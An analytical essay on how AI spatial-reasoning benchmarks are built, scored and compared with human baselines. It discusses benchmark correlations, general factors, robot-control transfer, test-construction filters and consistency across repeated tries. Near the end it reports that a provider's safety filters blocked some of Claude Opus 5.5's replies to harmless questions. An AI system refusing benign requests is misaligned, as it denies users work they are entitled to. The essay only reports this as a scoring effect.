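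In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared their benchmark with others on a similar subject. Of the papers that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a definition that other researchers would contest. The definition of "spatial competence" could also be contested, since the term covers tasks ranging from labelling the corners of a square to blowing up a mountain.

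Answering the first two questions requires results from many models. Three models are far too few, because two unrelated tasks will rank them in the same order by chance one time in six.

Across their 51 models, Navasardyan and Davtyan found an average rank correlation of 0.49 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlations ranged from almost exactly zero to 0.88, and none were negative. So the benchmarks agree to some extent, but a model's rank on one is often a poor guide to its rank on another. The lowest correlation was between VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of rooms, and BLINK, a broader test of visual perception.

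Noise probably explains some of the disagreement between benchmarks. One of the pointing benchmarks has 100 questions, so its scores have a margin of error of up to ±10 points. But its scores correlate at 0.86 with those of the other pointing benchmark, which has 200 questions, so short tests can still agree.

*SpatialTree* (2025) compares narrower abilities within one benchmark. Scores on complex tasks, such as route planning and causal reasoning, correlate strongly with each other, while scores on basic perceptual tasks correlate weakly. The researchers suggest that complex tasks draw on overlapping skills. This is plausible, but the scores may also correlate because complex tasks all depend on general reasoning unrelated to space.

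### The general factor

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, whatever the subject. Researchers often summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single underlying quantity that accounts for as much of the variation in scores as possible. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance across ten common benchmarks and 156 models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the figure at almost 70% and finds signs of up to two more factors. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but covers only five benchmarks and 19 models.

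A strong factor can appear even if the tests don't draw on a single ability. Suppose two models from 2024 score 30 and 40 on test A, and 40 and 30 on test B. Two models from 2026 score 70 and 80 on test A, and 80 and 70 on test B. Within each year, the model that is better at A is worse at B. Over all four models, however, the correlation is 0.88, because the newer models score higher on both tests.

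In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested how much release dates matter, using a July 2026 leaderboard with twelve benchmarks of knowledge, coding and professional work. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance, and a model's release date predicted about half of the variation in that factor. Removing the effect of release dates lowered the factor's share to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain because only 96 model configurations had complete results, and its 95% interval includes zero.

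The most direct evidence for spatial tests again comes from Navasardyan and Davtyan, who compared the main factor behind their twelve benchmarks with the main factor behind nine general ones. The general benchmarks cover areas such as graduate-level science, document reading and video understanding. The rank correlation was 0.95, so averaging many spatial tests ranks models in nearly the same order as averaging many general ones.

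The researchers then removed the effect of general capability from every spatial score and correlated what was left. The average strength of the correlations fell from 0.49 to 0.25. Unrelated rankings of about 50 models would average 0.11 by chance, so the benchmarks still share something beyond general capability. But only three pairs of benchmarks kept most of their agreement, and two of those are the near-duplicates. This looks more like several narrow skills, such as pointing, than one broad spatial ability.

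In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model's spatial training changes and everything else stays the same, which correlations can't show. They trained pairs of models on the same text and image captions, but replaced the images with blank placeholders for one model in each pair, then tested both with text alone. Average scores on 15 language benchmarks were almost the same. In the largest pair, the model trained with images did better at locating things, navigating and planning with symbols, but its gains in geometry and spatial relations were less consistent.

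This is some evidence that spatial and verbal performance can change separately, since the images helped one and not the other. It also counts against a single spatial ability, because improving such an ability should have raised scores on every kind of spatial task. The largest models had only 3 billion active parameters, so the pattern may differ in much larger ones.

### Performance outside the test

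A buyer usually wants to know whether a high score on a spatial test predicts success at a real job, such as controlling a robot. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned vision-language models into robot controllers by adding a small network that outputs movements, then trained them all on the same robot data. Across three simulators, a model's general test scores poorly predicted how well it controlled the robot. Training a model beforehand on skills such as pointing and judging depth didn't reliably improve its control.

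This is a strong reason not to treat a score on a pointing benchmark as a sign that a robot will pick up the right cup. But the experiment has limits. Most of the models had between 1 and 10 billion parameters, and training them for control may have overwritten some of what they had learned earlier. In one of the simulators, each model had only 96 trials, so the results have a margin of error of about ±10 points and are too noisy for any test to predict very well.

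Success in a robot simulator is also an unstable measure. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) reports that one benchmark adds extra parameters to the text of most instructions. Removing them raised the success rates of two models by up to 51.7 percentage points and changed those of eight others by no more than 8.2. A spatial test that failed to predict the original results might predict the new ones better or worse.

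Even a reliable success rate combines spatial understanding with recognising objects, following instructions and moving the arm. *Spa-Bench* (2026) separates these on a real robot by adding control trials that require the same movement but no spatial reasoning. If a robot can put a cup on a marked spot but not "to the left of the plate", arm movement isn't causing the failure. Comparing results with control trials like these would measure spatial reasoning better than overall success does.

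None of the twelve benchmarks that Navasardyan and Davtyan audited measures success on a physical system. Other fields have a similar gap. According to Bean and colleagues, fewer than 10% of benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the papers compare their results with a more realistic setting. To check the Spatial Competence Benchmark, a tester could give a few dozen models real packing or surveying jobs and see whether the benchmark predicts the results better than a general test does. If it didn't, there would be little reason to use it to predict performance on those jobs.

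### What an overall score is good for

Overall scores are still useful because a single task is often too small to distinguish models reliably. A score on nine pass/fail subtasks has a margin of error of about ±33 percentage points, so a model that passes six and one that passes three may be equally good. Averaging over many tasks reduces the effect of chance and of quirks in individual prompts and graders.

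An overall score also works well when models are far apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is about 23 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on the Spatial Competence Benchmark, with a margin of about ±11 points even after accounting for related subtasks. Sonnet comes last whether subtasks, groups or tasks count equally. In the EASI study, GPT-5 beat the smallest model tested on all eight benchmarks, so no reasonable choice of weights would reverse that result. A reader who wants to rule out weak models doesn't need the details of each task.

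The general factor also supports using a single number, because it means that an average helps predict scores on tasks it doesn't include. Zhu used models' average on the other benchmarks to predict their scores on benchmarks of professional work, and this explained 77% of the variation. Using three factors instead of one average raised the figure only to 81%. But the average predicts these scores because of what the benchmarks have in common, so the result supports overall scores as a measure of general capability more than of spatial ability.

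Averages are also convenient for tracking progress if the tasks, weights and test conditions stay fixed. A rise then shows that the model has improved on at least one task, and the individual task scores show which. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's overall score rose by 8.8 points when it got access to tools. Two tasks, Delaunay triangulation and Hyper-Snake, accounted for two thirds of that rise, and Gemini got worse at three of the other twenty tasks.

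## Comparing models with people and with earlier models

A human baseline, the score of people who took the same test under stated conditions, puts a model's score in context. But the tester chooses the participants, the help they get and the test's format, and each choice can widen or narrow the gap between people and models.

### How testers make a human baseline

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 short questions that people should find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. About a fifth of the questions are spatial. The full set forms 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. People answered only the original questions, four people to each, working at their own pace with nothing but pen and paper or a plain notepad.

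On the first 315 original questions, people were right 80.3% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people had solved, and removed others with unclear wording or doubtful answers. On the remaining 136, people were right 90.8% of the time. Some of that rise is luck. Even if each person had the same 80.3% chance of solving every question, keeping only the questions that at least three people solved would raise the score to about 88%. Four new people would therefore probably score below 90.8% on the same 136 questions.

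The ban on tools also lowers the human score. When four people had to list the capital letters in a sentence, three left out a letter or added one, which a simple text search would have prevented. The ban makes the comparison fair, because the models had no tools either. But anyone deciding whether to give a job to a model should compare it with a person who has the usual software.

For *Same Space or Not*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited ten adults through their personal networks. One person answered each question, and 833 of the 1,000 answers were right, so the 83.3% baseline is the score of an average individual. A majority vote among three people on each question could have scored about 93%, assuming their mistakes were independent. Other testers compare models with the median person. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer actions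 than the median player on 96% of the levels in those games, though the share would be lower against the best player.

If people watch a video and models get only still images, part of the gap between their scores comes from the format. 101.5 The Fox's *AI Is Worse Than Humans At Putting Furniture Together* describes Flat-Pack Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos of furniture assembly. People got more than 94% right and the best model about 41%, but people's accuracy fell by more than 50% when still images replaced the video.

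*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 people and 25 models on 522 questions about pictures and video clips. GPT-6 Astra received each clip as at most 500 still frames, which is one frame every 3.4 seconds for the longest clip, at 28 minutes. This could have affected the results, but people also led by 94.1% to 55.6% on single pictures, so the missing frames can't explain most of the gap.

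### Why one model gets such different scores

In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model draws the floor plan of an apartment from about 20 photos. GPT-6 Astra took this test and the three above (the Pro version took Same Space or Not), so the large differences in its scores must come mostly from the tests.

| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's First Exam | Answer a short, easy question | 96.8% | 97.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 90.8% |
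| Humanity's Sixth Sense | Work out what a picture or clip implies | 53.6% | 53.6% | 93.1% |
| Same Space or Not | Find the view of a room that contradicts three others | 39.7% | 39.7% | 83.3% |
| Blueprint-Bench 2 | Draw a floor plan from photos | 0.497 | 0.586 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 0.586 |

The first two tests contain nearly opposite kinds of question. Guo and colleagues excluded any question that a sharp close-up would settle, so they would probably have excluded the one about the coffee mugs. Their own questions require a step beyond seeing the picture clearly. One picture shows a diver and a black fish, and the question is whether the diver can see the fish. GPT-6 Astra answered yes, but the fish is behind the diver.

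Even so, failures on both tests seem to come mostly from misreading what is visible. Claude Opus 5 sorted 8,573 failures on Humanity's Sixth Sense by cause and attributed 53% to misreading something visible, such as a size or the direction someone faces, and only 5% to faulty reasoning. In a similar analysis by Kelly and colleagues, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading the picture, though their questions cause such errors much less often.

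Each question in Same Space or Not shows four views of a room, one of which shows it after a change. In one example, a basketball is missing from views A and C. View C doesn't include the place where the ball should be, but view A does, so A is the odd one out.

GPT-6 Astra Pro found 92.1% of the cases where two objects swapped places, close to people's 97.0%. It found only 7.2% of the rotated objects, compared with 76.0% for people. Rotations make up more than a third of the questions, so they lower the overall score. If the six kinds of change counted equally, the model would score 55.9% and people 89.1%.

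A score of 7.2% is far below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the model isn't simply guessing when it fails. Many questions include a decoy, an unchanged view that looks odd because of its angle. Cao and colleagues refined these decoys after studying which views earlier models wrongly chose. In a trial with 100 questions, they replaced the decoy with a clear frontal view in four of the six categories. GPT-6 Astra Pro then found every removed or swapped object.

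Blueprint-Bench 2 uses a scale on which random plans score 0 and a perfect plan scores 1, so a score of 0.586 doesn't mean that 58.6% of the plans were right. Half of the score depends on the connections between rooms. The grader counts the connections that appear in both the drawn plan and the real one, and divides by the number that appear in either. Suppose a hall has doors to a kitchen, a bathroom, a bedroom and a living room. A model that leaves out the bathroom door and adds one between the kitchen and the living room gets 3/5, or 0.6, for this part. None of the six parts of the score measures room size, and a mirror image of the correct plan gets full marks, although a builder couldn't use it.

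Gemini 4 Carbon's tie with people is weaker evidence than it looks. The model's score covers 50 apartments, while the human score covers only 12, which may be easier or harder than the rest. The model also kept notes from one apartment to the next, so it could learn from more examples. People scored well below 1 themselves, so a model could match them without drawing reliable plans.

### How questions get into the test

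Many testers keep a question only if some model fails it. This can create a gap between people and models where none existed. Suppose a tester writes 1,000 questions, and people and a current model each get 90% of them right. The tester keeps only the 100 that the model got wrong. If people's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, they still score about 90%, while the model scores 0. A second model that is no better than the first, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, also scores about 90%, which looks like enormous progress.

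Real models share many of their mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller. It also depends on how strict the filter is. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question if at least one of five models failed at least one of four attempts. Even if every model had a 95% chance of success on every attempt, a question would pass this filter 64% of the time. The filter therefore let through many questions that models usually get right. In addition, 16 of the 18 models in the main results came out after the researchers finished collecting questions. The loose filter and the newer models help explain how the top scores can be so high on a test of known weaknesses.

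*HumanSightBench* (2026) argues that testers should not rely on models' results when establishing whether people can solve a question. Guo and colleagues come close to this by having three reviewers in turn approve each question, which left only 522 of 3,466. This avoids biasing the test against particular models, but it raises the human score by removing the questions that people disagree about.

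Some of the remaining answers are debatable. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), from one of the two companies behind the test, includes a question about which side of a painting's frame a traveller entered from. The reference answer is the bottom edge. Three models, GPT-6 Astra among them, chose the lower left on all three of their attempts and got no credit. Another question is whether two more books would fit in a space on a shelf. The reference answer is yes, but only if someone first pushes the other books together. A handful of such cases can't explain a 40-point gap, but they suggest that part of it comes from differences in how people and models interpret questions.

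### How fast results expire

The human score on a fixed test changes little over time, while the best model's score can be out of date within months.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| SnorkelSpatial | 73.9% (GPT-5) | 99% (GPT-5.4) |
| Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test | 28% (best model in November 2025) | About 80% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| Blueprint-Bench 2 | 0.362 (GPT-5.5, a leader at the launch in May 2026) | 0.586 (Gemini 4 Carbon, autumn 2026) |

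In a short sample question from SnorkelSpatial, the text-only board test, a piece faces south and the model must say which way it faces after four actions. Only the last action, a half-turn of the whole board, affects the answer, which is north. Grok 4 Fast had the highest score among the earlier models, 84.9%, so the record rose by 14 points rather than the 25 points measured from GPT-5. A score of 99% on the test's 330 questions means about three errors. The test is saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for it to separate them, and Snorkel AI now lists it as archived.

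In the furniture test, the model has to find the mistake in a badly assembled piece of IKEA furniture by comparing a photo of it with the instructions. The test has 60 photos, according to DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*, so the margin of error is about 10 points, and a rise of 52 points is far too large to be chance. But if all 60 photos contain a mistake, as this description suggests, the test can't measure how often a model would find fault with correctly built furniture. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026) adds that the model is still too slow to guide someone during assembly. Neither report gives a human score, so the result shows progress but not how the model compares with people.

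Reported gaps between people and models can be out of date, so it helps to check which models were tested. SpatialViz-Bench has 1,180 generated multiple-choice questions about tasks such as mentally folding and rotating objects. Epoch AI reports that people score about 82% on it and that current models score far lower. But Epoch AI copies the model scores from the original paper and updates them only when the paper changes, so the "current" models may be several generations old. Even the autumn 2026 results for Humanity's Sixth Sense and Same Space or Not come from GPT-6 Astra rather than the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and both gaps have probably narrowed since.

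Changes to a test can also make earlier and later scores hard to compare. The first version of the floor-plan test, *Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025), scored plans partly on how the rooms ranked by size. The second version doesn't list this among its criteria, so scores from the two versions can't be treated as one trend.

### What a rise can mean

A higher score may reflect a broader ability, training on similar tasks or a better test setup. To measure the effect of such training, Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on 700 of their questions and tested it on 201 others, set in rooms it had not seen. Its accuracy rose from 21.9% to 33.3% when the training examples gave only the right answer, and to 41.8% when they also explained what had changed.

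That is slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra Pro's 39.7% on the full test. Such a small model is very unlikely to be better than GPT-6 Astra at spatial reasoning in general, so training on these particular kinds of change can evidently produce a score this high. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) name training for a benchmark as one reason models can do better on tests than at work.

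Some of what the small model learned carried over to new rooms, but the improvement was narrow. Adding explanations raised its score on rotated objects from 32.8% to 58.2%, while its score on changed details stayed at 15.0%. Its answers also depended on the order of the pictures. Its accuracy averaged 38.9% across four orders, but it answered only 11.9% of the questions correctly in all four.

Testing models on a kind of task they weren't trained for is a better way to look for a broad ability. SpaceCast-Bench shows a model a room and asks where things would be after a change, such as moving the bed 1.5 metres north. Leiphone's *VLM 在预测性空间推理上的缺口还有多大* reports that six models specially trained on spatial tasks scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, while guessing would score 25.9%. The best general model scored 58.0% and people scored 87.2%. The specialised models did especially badly on objects that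 move together, such as a cup on top of a book. One scored 13.4% on these questions, compared with 80.4% for the general model Qwen3.7-Plus. Some of the specialised models are small, which may explain part of the difference, but their training clearly didn't prepare them for this test.

Changing how a model is tested can raise its score as much as switching to a newer model. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, Claude Opus 5 scored about 31% when it answered in one go. On 388 of the questions, Guo and colleagues let it work as an agent that could crop and zoom, and it scored 51.3%. The next version, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 44.6% without such tools. Closer inspection helped models notice details they had missed, but it didn't reduce errors about depth, such as assuming that two things that overlap in a photo are next to each other.

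Cao and colleagues also retested GPT-6 Astra Pro with added help on 100 questions where it had originally scored 24%. Advice on how to compare the views raised the score to 40%, and adding the exact position and angle of each camera raised it to 61%. The first gain is hard to interpret because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that gave an original score of 24%, well below the model's usual rate, so simply asking again might have raised the score. The second gain is better evidence because it comes from comparing two new runs. It was largely due to moved objects, where accuracy rose from 20% to 70%. This suggests that the model had trouble working out where the cameras were.

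### Right once or right every time

Most scores in this section give the chance that a single answer is right. A user who relies on a model every day also needs to know whether it will be right again tomorrow, or when the question changes slightly. Kelly and colleagues test this by asking each question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four of them, picked at random, are all right is

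C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Each question's score is 100% if the model answers it correctly in all six attempts, 33% for five correct answers, 7% for four and zero for fewer. A family's score is the product of its four question scores. If a model gets three of the questions right every time and misses the fourth once, it has 23 right answers out of 24, or 96%, but the family's score is 33%.

| Model | A single try | Four tries at each question in a family, all right |
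|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The stricter measure makes a nearly saturated test useful again for telling models apart. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are one point apart on a single try, which is within the margin of error, but nine points apart when every answer has to be right. On the spatial families alone, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 90.1% by this measure. Blocked replies also count as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% overall if the provider's safety filters had not blocked some of its replies to harmless questions.

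Kelly and colleagues conclude that lack of ability is rarely why leading models fail these questions, since the top models got at least one of 16 tries right in nearly every family. But a model can meet that standard by solving one variant once and failing the other three every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors look quite consistent. If they were random, a 97.8% success rate would give 16 right answers in a row only 70% of the time, but the observed figure is 92.4%. The model seems to fail the same few questions repeatedly, about 2% of the total, and asking it again won't help with those. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model never gets right and half from answers that vary between tries.

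People have no score on this stricter measure, because each person answered a question only once. Someone with a 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly, independent of the others, would get all four in a family right 68% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra may already be more consistent than a typical person. The variants may also differ in difficulty. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. Without human answers to the variants, it is unclear whether people would also find that one harder.
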